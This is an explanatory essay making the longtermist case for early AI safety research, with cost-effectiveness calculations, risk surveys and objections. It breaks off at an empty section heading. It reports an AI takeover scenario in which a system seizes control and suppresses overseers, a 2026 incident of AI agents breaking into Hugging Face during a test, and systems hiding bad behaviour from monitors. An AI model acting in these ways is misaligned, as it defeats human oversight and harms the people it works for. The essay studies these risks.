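# AI safety as a longtermist research priority: the case for building the field before it is needed

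## The argument and the ideas it rests on

AI safety is research meant to ensure that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not cause severe harm. Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned that the far future goes well. Over the past decade or so a number of longtermists, several of them at Oxford, have argued that AI safety deserves money and researchers early, before anyone has built the systems that worry them. Part of their reason is the size of the danger. The other part is that nobody yet knows what a good outcome would be, or which steps lead to it, and that finding out takes time. In steps, the argument runs like this:

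1. Advanced AI may settle, for a very long time, how well the future goes.
2. It is unclear what a good outcome would be and which steps lead there.
3. We can expect research to make this clearer.
4. The research must start well before anyone needs its results.
5. An extra unit of resources does more good here than in other causes.

The conclusion is that people who give great weight to the long-term future should build the field now. Field-building means adding to the people, money, institutions and skills available for later direct work, which is work on the problem itself.

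The numbered argument is a reconstruction. Its premises come from different authors, who wrote them for different purposes and not as steps of one proof. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue for premise 1, that AI could fix the course of the future, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. For premise 2, that the goal is unclear, the evidence is what people close to the field say about themselves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, MacAskill said that although he is a moral philosopher he has "no clue what that good society looks like", meaning one in which people and advanced AI live together in a morally respectable way. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* illustrates the uncertainty about steps. In late 2022, researchers wrote to 229 people they thought knowledgeable, asking for each person's main plan for reaching lasting good outcomes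 and for views on funding 53 possible intermediate goals; 107 people replied. The researchers said they asked because "limited strategic clarity" seemed to be a key bottleneck.

For premise 3, the closest source is again Greaves and MacAskill, who describe research as a "meta-option". Even if no action available today looks better for the far future than the best short-term charity looks for the present, more information might very probably change that for at least one action. In that case, funding the research may be the best thing to do now, provided that later governments and donors take notice of the results. MacAskill similarly writes in *How to Make the Future Better*, a list of possible projects from Forethought, a research group he works with, that in many cases the most important next step is further research. Premise 4, the demand for an early start, grew out of a debate about timing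 that began in 2014, and premise 5 grew out of the way some philanthropists compare causes.

### Longtermism and expected value

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, rest longtermism on two claims. The first is the empirical claim that the future could hold vastly more people than are alive today. The second is the moral claim that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. This rules out what economists call pure time preference, which is preferring good things sooner merely because they are sooner. It still allows preferring a pound today to a pound in ten years, because people expect to be richer by then and an extra pound matters less to a richer person. That reason does not apply to pain. If the choice were between sparing one person torture a decade from now and sparing two people the same torture a century from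 now, with nothing else at stake, Greaves and colleagues think you should plainly spare the two.

Strong longtermism goes further. It is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. Greaves and MacAskill give this an exact form with two clauses, both of which concern the most important decisions that people now face:

- every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future;
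- every option that is near-best overall brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future.

The far future begins at some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years from the decision. The decisions they have in mind are how a society spends its money when it has not tied the money to any one cause, how an individual does the same, and how an individual chooses a career. "Benefits" here means benefits in prospect, given what the decider knows at the time; an action can be the right bet and still turn out badly. And this version of the thesis is about which options are better, which leaves open whether anyone has a duty to take them. (The same paper argues for a duty separately.)

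The usual measure of an uncertain benefit is its expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. Large possibilities therefore count for a lot even when they are unlikely, which matters throughout the debate. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number of future people, whereas a small chance of an enormous population can multiply it many times.

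People dispute how much a longtermist must accept. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish two positions. The minimal one holds that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to the risks that advanced technology poses to humanity's whole future. It may not bear on most other choices, and it may require only a fairly modest sum, perhaps under 2% of world output. The expansive one holds that there are many different ways to improve the far future greatly, that effects on the far future determine which option is better in nearly every choice people make, and that this would stay true for decades even if more than half of world output went to such work. Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument supports only the minimal position.

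The case for early AI safety research is aimed at the same people as the minimal position, though much of what it recommends would reduce the danger only indirectly. Training a researcher, for example, lowers risk only once the researcher does something useful. Greaves and Tarsney allow for such indirect work, and one of their examples is better forecasting of when AI will arrive and who will build it first.

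80,000 Hours points out in *Longtermism* that accepting the view does not by itself settle how best to help the future in practice.

### Persistent states and existential catastrophe

A natural doubt about longtermism is that the effects of an action fade. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis. On this hypothesis, the expected difference between two actions shrinks so quickly over time that near-term effects matter most. They accept that this is true of some decisions, but argue that there are exceptions and that we can describe them in general terms.

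Greaves and colleagues explain persistent states with a golf ball on a putting green in a gusty wind. While the ball is on the turf, it rolls back and forth, and a nudge now has little predictable effect on where it will be in an hour. If it drops into the hole, it stays there. Being in the hole is a persistent state. Formally, the history of the world is a path through the set of all states the world could be in at a moment, and a persistent state is a region of that set where the path, once it enters, is expected to stay for an extremely long time.

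Greaves and MacAskill derive from this a set of conditions under which an action's effects do not fade over time. There must be at least two persistent states, one much better than the other. The world must not be in either yet, but it might settle into one in the foreseeable future. We must also be able to do something now that changes the odds of which one it settles into. Nobody has to predict events over thousands of years, because the state would persist once the world reached it.

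Human extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve a second time. Survival is also persistent, though less reliably. Extinction is also the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, a term that includes any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) described existential risks as those that "threaten the entire future of humanity". Including catastrophes other than extinction matters for AI, because several of the outcomes that worry longtermists leave a great many beings alive.

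Greaves and MacAskill describe two such outcomes. In the first, a takeover, people build an AI system about as capable as a human, which designs better and better versions of itself and soon far exceeds human ability. Resources and safety from interference help with almost any aim, so the system has reason to seize control and remove or suppress the people who might stop it. In the second, entrenchment, an authoritarian state develops such AI first, with enough of a lead to dominate the rest of the world. AI police and an AI army make revolt impossible, and before the ruler dies, he hands power to an AI successor that has his goals.

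These states are persistent because software does not age. A system in control could copy itself from one machine to the next for as long as civilisation lasts. It might also spread widely, since a large population and territory are useful for many purposes. Whether the result is good or bad therefore depends less on how many beings exist than on the goals of whatever is in charge. Anyone who hopes to influence those goals needs some idea of which ones would be good.

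### How longtermists compare causes

Premise 5 is a claim about marginal value, which is the good done by one more unit of money or work beyond what people already contribute. An enormous problem can still be a poor use of the next dollar if little can be done about it or the best opportunities are already taken.

The common tool for such comparisons came from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. It assesses a problem by its importance (how many it affects and how deeply), its tractability (whether more resources would bring real progress) and its neglectedness (how little attention it gets from others relative to its size). The tool is also used outside longtermism and AI. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) illustrates it with lead exposure, which does widespread damage to health and incomes in poorer countries and gets little money from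 governments or donors, though early evidence suggests it can be reduced. In 2016, Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a high priority because it judged them outstanding on the three criteria combined.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the three headings into quantities, under the names scale, solvability and neglectedness. The definitions make them multiply out to the figure one wants:

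good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

For example, suppose that solving a problem completely would give people a million extra years of healthy life, that the world spends $10 million a year on it, and that doubling the spending would solve 1% of it. The second $10 million would then buy 10,000 healthy years, at $1,000 each. If the world were already spending $100 million, and doubling that would still solve only 1%, each healthy year would cost $10,000, even though the problem would be just as bad. 80,000 Hours generally expects diminishing returns like these because people take the best opportunities first, and each doubling of spending achieves roughly as much as the one before it but costs twice as much.

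80,000 Hours itself lists several weaknesses of the method. Narrow problems such as malaria tend to score better than broad ones such as global health, so the way a cause is defined can inflate its score. Neglect is a good sign only if others have stayed away for bad reasons. Solvability is usually the hardest of the three factors to score because it requires predicting future progress, and when that progress depends on new techniques, the score is a matter of judgement. Scoring is harder still when the goal is unclear, since it is not obvious what solving 1% of the problem would mean.

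### What AI safety research consists of

AI safety research has a technical side and a governance side, though some authors, including Greaves and MacAskill, use "AI safety" only for the technical side. Much technical work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Among the organisations doing this work, Greaves and MacAskill name university centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, independent groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and teams inside the companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governance research studies the laws, institutions and agreements under which people build and use AI, especially how countries and companies might cooperate. The two sides depend on each other. According to an essay on AI governance from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, safe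 systems become harder to build when laboratories or countries believe they are in a race that only one can win. An agreement to build only safe systems is also of little use if no one can tell which systems are safe.

### How the question of timing arose

People were working on AI safety long before advanced AI looked near. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, records that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. In July 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord considered when to do such work in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He cited a recent survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040; among leading AI researchers it was 2050. Those figures put most of the danger 25 to 35 years away, and Ord asked which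 kinds of work were worth doing so far ahead, given that it is hard to see what will help against a distant threat. Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that the date was uncertain, and that this was a reason to do more direct work early. He too wrote that "almost everyone agrees" AI was much more likely to come after 2035 than within the two decades before it.

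Both men were writing about timelines, a person's probabilities for when transformative AI (AI capable enough to change civilisation) will arrive. Timelines had shortened by the time the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* returned to the question, and it had to allow for a wait of less than ten years. There was also far more money to consider. The paper cites a rough estimate that the funds of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, grew by 37% a year between 2015 and 2021.

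## How much is at stake, and how far the case depends on longtermism

The first premise is that advanced AI may settle how well the future goes, either through an AI takeover or through an entrenched regime. A takeover happens because the AI has goals that nobody meant to give it, whereas an entrenched regime may own AI that does exactly what the regime wants. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a ruler who writes his goals directly into his AI successor, lets it learn them from how he speaks and acts, or even has his brain scanned and run as software. Success at alignment would guard against a takeover, but governance research would still be needed to prevent a dictator from aligning an AI with himself.

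Whether either route makes AI safety a priority depends on how likely such an outcome is and on what money can do about it.

### The $1 billion calculation

Greaves and MacAskill use malaria bednets as their benchmark for near-term good. Distributing insecticide-treated nets saves a life for around $4,000 on average, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Few programmes with rigorous evidence do better.

Greaves and MacAskill then give three estimates of the expected number of future people. The "restricted" estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes ten billion people a century, on Earth only, for a million years. The "low" estimate is 10¹⁸, and a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity settles the Solar System is enough to reach it. The main estimate, 10²⁴, gives some weight to settlement further out and to conscious software. They think every reasonable estimate is at least as high as the main one, but they include the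 other two because they accept that a case resting only on small chances of space settlement would worry people.

The calculation itself is short:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, over the coming century, is at least 0.1%.
2. Spending $1 billion carefully would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.
3. So $1 billion lowers the risk by 1% of 0.1%, which is 0.001%, or one in 100,000.
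4. Multiply by the number of future people, then divide by ten million, because $1 billion contains ten million lots of $100.

Assuming 10¹⁴ future people, step 4 gives 100 lives saved per $100. Greaves and colleagues reach the same rate in pounds, calculating that a £10,000 donation does as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The same donation to the best short-term charities would save about four.

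The table shows results for different inputs. The first four are Greaves and MacAskill's own, and the three for living people are calculated here using the same method.

| Who counts | Chance of AI catastrophe | Share that $1 billion prevents | Lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ future people | 0.1% | 1% | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ future people | 0.1% | 1% | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ future people | 0.1% | 1% | 100 |
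| 10¹⁴ future people | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 8 billion living people | 0.1% | 1% | 0.008 |
| 8 billion living people | 1% | 1% | 0.08 |
| 8 billion living people | 10% | 1% | 0.8 |
| *Bednets, for comparison* | | | *0.025* |

Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They base the 0.1% risk on expert judgement, which they say tends to put the risk at 1–10%, and go well below that range to be cautious. The 1% in step 2 is the least well-supported number in the calculation. It is their own estimate of what a billion dollars would do, and no survey or track record supports it.

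The calculation leaves room for error. On the restricted estimate, $100 would still match bednets if the assumed effect were 4,000 times smaller. But a sceptic's assumptions can exceed that margin. In the fourth row, the catastrophe is 100 times less likely and the money is 1,000 times less effective at preventing it, so bednets do far more good. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination unreasonable, but they concede that the point is contentious and list the cost-effectiveness numbers among the weakest parts of their case. The calculation also assumes that the spending helps more than it backfires, which people who think we are clueless about long-run effects would dispute.

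The rows for living people leave out longtermism. At a risk of 0.1%, AI safety saves about a third as many lives per dollar as bednets. It overtakes them once the risk passes roughly 0.3%, and at 10% it saves about 32 times as many. These figures are generous to AI safety in one respect, because they assume that the catastrophe kills everybody and comes while today's population is still alive. If it came in eighty years, few people alive today would still be living, and a permanent dictatorship might not kill many people.

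The case depends most on longtermism when estimates of the risk, or of how much money can reduce it, are low. Someone who thinks that the risk is 10%, and that a billion dollars would remove a hundredth of it, can favour AI safety over bednets while caring only about people now alive. If they thought the risk was 0.1%, or that the money would do much less, they would have to count future people too to reach the same conclusion.

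### Which moral assumptions the long-term case needs

For those who do count future people, a few moral assumptions matter a great deal and others matter less than one might expect.

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat the argument. At 1% a year, a benefit a thousand years away counts for about one twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today. They point out that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided. In a survey of academics who specialise in discounting, 38% agreed with a rate of zero.

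The case depends less on views about population. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, so it is good to improve people's lives but not, in itself, good to create more happy people. On this view, extinction would be bad for those who die in it, but the billions who never come to exist would not add to the loss. A philanthropist who holds it therefore has much less reason to guard against asteroids. Greaves and MacAskill argue that she still has reason to work on AI, because in both of their AI scenarios a very large population may exist either way, and the work affects how well those beings live. People who expect the future to be miserable on the whole may doubt that preventing extinction is good, but they too can want a long-lasting civilisation to be less miserable.

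The reply works only if AI systems can fare well or badly, because they might make up almost all of the large population after a takeover. It also does not cover an AI that kills everyone and leaves behind nothing that can feel. That would be an ordinary extinction, the outcome that the public warnings of 2026 have mostly been about.

### What probabilities people give

The best-known estimates come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in ten from AI, about one in thirty from engineered pandemics, one in a thousand from climate change, and one in six from all causes together. He reached the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives.

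Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the main AI research venues. Its 2023 survey asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that question. AI Impacts collected its fourth round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more, based on the survey team's pooling of three versions of the question.

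Some people in the AI industry give similar odds over a much shorter period. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

| Estimate | AI | Engineered pandemics | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 (existential catastrophe within 100 years) | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
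| Greaves and MacAskill, 2021 (as bad as extinction, within 100 years) | at least 0.1% | about 0.005%, including natural pandemics | – |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey (extinction or disempowerment, no date) | median 5%, mean 16.2% | – | – |
| AI Impacts, late 2024 survey (same question) | median 10%, mean 18.3% | – | – |
| Hubinger, 2026 (extinction within ten years) | over 10% | – | – |

These figures measure different things. The AI Impacts question has no time limit and includes outcomes in which people survive without power, so its 10% is a milder claim than Hubinger's. Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic figure averages two older methods of estimation that give very low risks, and leaves out a third that gives a much higher one. Ord's 3% is a personal judgement. The 600-fold gap between these two pandemic estimates shows how little evidence is available.

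The results also depend on who answers. About 10% of the nearly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to its latest survey responded, and its organisers think that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The audience at a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% when asked much the same question before the event began, which shows how far selection can move the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts frames its question, and cites critics who say that speculation about extinction draws attention from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The survey's lead replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method's robustness.

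Even the best-placed experts are guessing at the size of the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% risk within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added in the same interview, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, that "nobody knows how to estimate it."

The $1 billion calculation, though, only requires that the risk not be far below 0.1%. It would still hold if the researchers' latest median estimate were a hundred times too high. Its assumption about the effect of the money is much easier to challenge than its assumption about the size of the risk.

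### If the danger never ends

One objection accepts that existential risk is high and argues that this weakens the case for reducing it. Thorstad (2022) makes this argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using a model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and develops it further in a later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*.

Suppose that each century of human history is worth the same amount, *v*, that the risk of extinction in every century is *r*, and that nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

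*v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk is 20% per century, humanity probably will not last long, so the whole future is worth only four centuries. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth nearly a thousand.

If someone reduces the risk in this century alone by a fraction *f*, the gain is *f* × *v*, which does not depend on *r*. Halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth the same as halving a risk of 2%. Halving the larger risk is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is shorter on average, and the two effects cancel. Removing this century's risk entirely would be worth one extra century, which is a lot of good but far less than the numbers in the first rows of the table above.

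The comparison looks worse for the pessimist if the work reduces risk by a fixed amount, say one percentage point, instead of a fixed fraction. A one-point reduction is worth a tenth as much when the risk is 20% per century as when it is 2%. Thorstad also considers cases where later centuries are more valuable than this one, and where today's work lowers the risk in all centuries. Neither change is enough to save the pessimist's argument. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth five-ninths of the value of one century.

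What does rescue her is a belief that the danger will end. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis: risk is high now, but if humanity gets through the next few centuries it will fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the perilous period lasts *N* centuries. Most of the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* then comes from

*r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *f* × (value of a safe future)

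Suppose the risk is 20% per century during a dangerous period and 0.1% per century afterwards. If the period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. (The text of both versions of *High risk, low reward* says 160, but the table and formula give 16.) If the period lasts ten centuries, the figure falls to 2.8, and at fifty it is 0.1. The paper compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend. She should do whatever she can to survive it, but if she faced the same chance every day for a year, she would be better off enjoying the time she had.

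Thorstad then examines three reasons for expecting safety soon. Humanity might grow wiser, but nobody has explained how this would cut risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Richer societies might choose to spend more on safety, as they do on clean air, but the economic model behind this idea treats consumption as the source of danger, while the pessimists mostly fear new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile AI that had already taken control of the Earth. Thorstad concludes in the 2022 version that the hypothesis is "probably false", but says in the later one only that it lacks good support.

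Both versions set aside a fourth reason, which matters most here. Advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage every other risk. Anyone who accepts premise 1 already believes something close to this, since the premise is that AI may fix the course of the future one way or the other. If it does so this century, *N* is 1, and in Thorstad's formula the value of reducing risk then rises in step with the risk, as one would intuitively expect. (For longer periods, it rises with the risk only until *r* reaches 1 ÷ *N*.) But premise 1 is not evidence for itself, and the claim that AI would lock in a *safe* future needs separate support from the claim that it could lock in a bad one.

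If the risk stays at 20% per century forever, with ten billion lives per century, the $1 billion calculation gives 0.05 lives saved per $100 for the same 0.001% reduction in risk. This is 1/2,000 of the result for 10¹⁴ future people, but still twice the figure for bednets. Thorstad's objection is strong against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, but much weaker against the claim that it is worth doing. He himself says that it may be quite valuable at present.

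### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Greaves and MacAskill think a different problem is one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail. They illustrate it with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die. Philosophers call a decision theory "fanatical" if it always prefers gambles like this, however small the chance, provided the prize is large enough.

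The alternatives have odd results too. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas construct a series of gambles that begins with a sure benefit and ends with a minuscule chance of something vast. Each step lowers the chance of winning very slightly and makes the prize much better. Anyone with consistent preferences who won't trade the sure benefit for the last gamble must refuse some step along the way, and so must turn down an improvement of any size to avoid a slight drop in probability, which seems far too timid. Greaves and MacAskill think that research into a better theory is at too early a stage to settle the matter.

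Greaves and MacAskill's more practical reply is that the probabilities in the AI case are not so tiny. Spending $1 billion for a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe is not obviously fanatical, since people sensibly wear helmets when cycling 35 miles, which carries a risk of death ten times smaller, about one in a million. This reply works better for governments than for individuals. If the effect is proportional to spending, a $10,000 donation has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting the catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill grant that we rarely act on chances that small, though they suspect that our intuitions about them are unreliable.

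The seriousness of the worry therefore depends on the size of the risk. At a risk of 10%, with the same assumption about what money achieves, $1 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing disaster, and the $10,000 donor has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance. Recent, higher estimates of the risk have made the case for AI safety look less dependent on a remote possibility. But the trillion lives per $100 in the first row of the table also depend on small chances of humanity spreading through space, which those estimates don't change. A reader who distrusts such chances can start from the third row, where the figure is 100 lives per $100.

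### Doubts that AI could cause such a catastrophe

Other critics reject the premise of Greaves and MacAskill's takeover story, that an AI could improve itself until it far exceeds human ability. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that philosophers who expect this have not supported the rate of growth they assume. He notes that good ideas tend to become harder to find, the slowest part of a process holds up the rest, hardware has physical limits, and huge increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, at the pace organisations learn to use it, and they think people can keep it under control by means familiar from other technologies.

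The events of 2026 have made the point about control harder to defend. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers soon reported similar incidents, according to a Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr. The Los Angeles Times reported that 700 AI agents were involved and that they did it to solve a problem. This resembles the first step of the takeover story, in which a system with an ordinary task adopts harmful means because they help, but it is a long way from the last step. The incident is evidence about how well companies control their current systems, but much weaker evidence about whether AI can improve itself at the speed that Thorstad doubts.

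It did change the public debate. In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In a newer survey of AI researchers, more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

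Sceptics reply that the warnings don't explain how the catastrophe would happen. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, considers a scenario in which an AI kills everyone with an engineered virus. He thinks the attempt would probably fail, because someone would have to make the virus after it was designed, and many steps would have to go right in the right order. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answers that a clever enough system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks it might use an automated laboratory and need no person. Both answers depend on AI being superior to humans, which Thorstad questions, so they give a sceptic little reason to change their mind.

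Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and these claims are not. The nearest thing to a remedy is the work of the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks specialists and experienced forecasters for specific predictions about AI and later checks their accuracy. A good record on small questions is some reason to trust a person on large ones, but it is indirect evidence, since nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

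To reject premise 1, a sceptic must be very confident that the critics are right. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that they are right and the risk is zero, and a 10% chance that the median researcher is right and the risk is 10%. Her overall estimate is then 1%, ten times the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill use. To get below 0.1%, she has to be more than 99% sure that the critics are right. Some critics may be that sure, but they mostly argue that others have failed to establish the danger, and such an argument seldom justifies 99% certainty that there is none.

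### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments also have a reason to reduce these risks that does not depend on longtermism. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (a co-author of *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*) make this case for the United States. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to regulations such as road safety rules.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics, and his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, to estimate a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. On these figures, the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

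Shulman and Thornley propose measures including AI safety research, better detection of new pathogens and arms control. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. For the United States alone, that would save about 181,500 lives in expectation. The Department of Transportation values a life saved at between $7 million and $16.5 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At the lowest of those values, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount it for the full ten years at 7% a year, the highest rate in official use, which leaves $646 billion. About $510 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even if future generations are given no weight.

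The key assumption is again how much the spending reduces the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-percentage-point reduction by arguing that the measures need only prevent a catastrophe in one in a thousand worlds like ours, which they call a low bar. This estimate is a judgement, like the one in the $1 billion calculation, but it has less room for error, because at these values the benefits would no longer cover the cost if the reduction were half as large.

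Shulman and Thornley also think that longtermists should ask governments only for policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. A policy that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelming would demand great sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters in a democracy would reject it. An ordinary cost-benefit policy could keep voters' support. They argue that it would also achieve nearly as much, because the measures that most reduce existential risk tend to pass the ordinary test too, and further spending would achieve much less. The main exceptions are projects such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. These do little for people alive today, and Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund them only as far as citizens want to pay for them.

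The case for paying for prevention is different for a government than for a donor choosing between causes. The American government will spend millions of dollars to save a life, whereas a donor can save one for about $4,000. If the measures have a one in a thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill five billion people, they save five million lives in expectation, at about $80,000 each. The government should clearly fund them. A donor who counts only living people, and who can fund only part of the package, would save twenty times as many lives per dollar with bednets. She has reason to prefer AI safety only if it is far more cost-effective than the package as a whole, or if she also counts people not yet born.

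## Three ways in which a good outcome can be unclear

The $1 billion calculation assumes that someone can spend the money carefully, which requires knowing what they are aiming for. According to Premise 2, they don't know. But "unclear outcomes" covers three different problems. The problem can be technical, as when an engineer doesn't know how to tell whether a powerful system is safe. It can be strategic, as when a donor doesn't know whether a law that slows AI down would make catastrophe less likely. Or it can be about ends, as when someone who expects humanity to survive doesn't know what future to aim for. MacAskill's remark that he has "no clue" what a good society of people and AI looks like is about ends, and the 2022 survey on 53 intermediate goals was about strategy, so neither is evidence that the technical question is open.

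### What would show that a system is aligned

Designers and users can want different things from an AI system, so any test of alignment has to specify whose intentions count. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the developer's intentions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They call it misuse when, for example, a user gets a system to help attack critical infrastructure against the developer's wishes. They call it misalignment when the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, such as by giving confident answers that pass human overseers' checks although it knows they are wrong. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly, to include a system that has come to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good.

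This definition gives engineers something definite to work on but leaves a lot out. A system that faithfully carried out its developer's plan to seize power would not count as misaligned. The definition also excludes harm that arises from interactions among many people, companies and AI systems when no single one is at fault. Shah and colleagues call this structural risk and set it aside, because addressing it often takes new norms or institutions. Solving the technical problem as they pose it would therefore not settle whose intentions an AI system ought to serve.

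The next difficulty is that nobody can wait for evidence of a harm that would seriously damage humanity as a whole. For most risks from new technology, Shah and colleagues favour "observe and mitigate": release the technology in stages, watch for harm, and tighten the safeguards where it appears. They warn that acting too early can backfire, and point to airline deregulation, which brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. That approach would not have worked for the Manhattan Project, where scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theory before the first test.

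AI developers also have to act early, but with less evidence. They face what Shah and colleagues, borrowing a term from the International AI Safety Report, call an evidence dilemma. They must prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make those safeguards necessary, and safeguards based on thin evidence are more likely to be useless or harmful. Some approaches to AI safety aim at theoretical guarantees like those the Manhattan Project scientists could calculate, but Shah and colleagues doubt that these will be ready in time, since they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030.

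They respond by working now on dangers whose underlying capabilities they can foresee, and deferring the rest until there is more evidence. The deferred dangers include those specific to superintelligence, as well as "goal drift", in which a system learns so much while in use that its aims change after its developers have tested it. Deferral is safe only if AI capabilities grow without sudden jumps, so that researchers can see a deferred danger before it arrives. Safety research must also keep pace if AI starts to speed up AI research.

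One of these deferrals has since become harder to defend. Shah and colleagues put off addressing goal drift partly because AI systems were poor at learning new skills on the spot, citing ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Scores on the first version have since risen sharply. A high score does not mean that a system's goals drift, and Shah and colleagues had other reasons for the deferral, including limits on how much step-by-step reasoning current designs allow. But they also said that developers should keep monitoring how well systems learn new skills, so as to notice when goal drift becomes more plausible.

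Developers would present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The simplest kind shows that the system cannot do the harm in question. Once it can, the developer has to show that the safeguards hold, usually by asking a team of experts to try to break them. Such tests can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues say that more research is needed to turn that measurement into an estimate of overall risk.

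Misalignment is harder to test for. Suppose a monitor catches a system behaving badly during training, and the developer uses the monitor's reports to train the behaviour away. The system may stop the behaviour or learn to hide it, and the monitor's reports would look the same either way.

### Which intermediate goals would help

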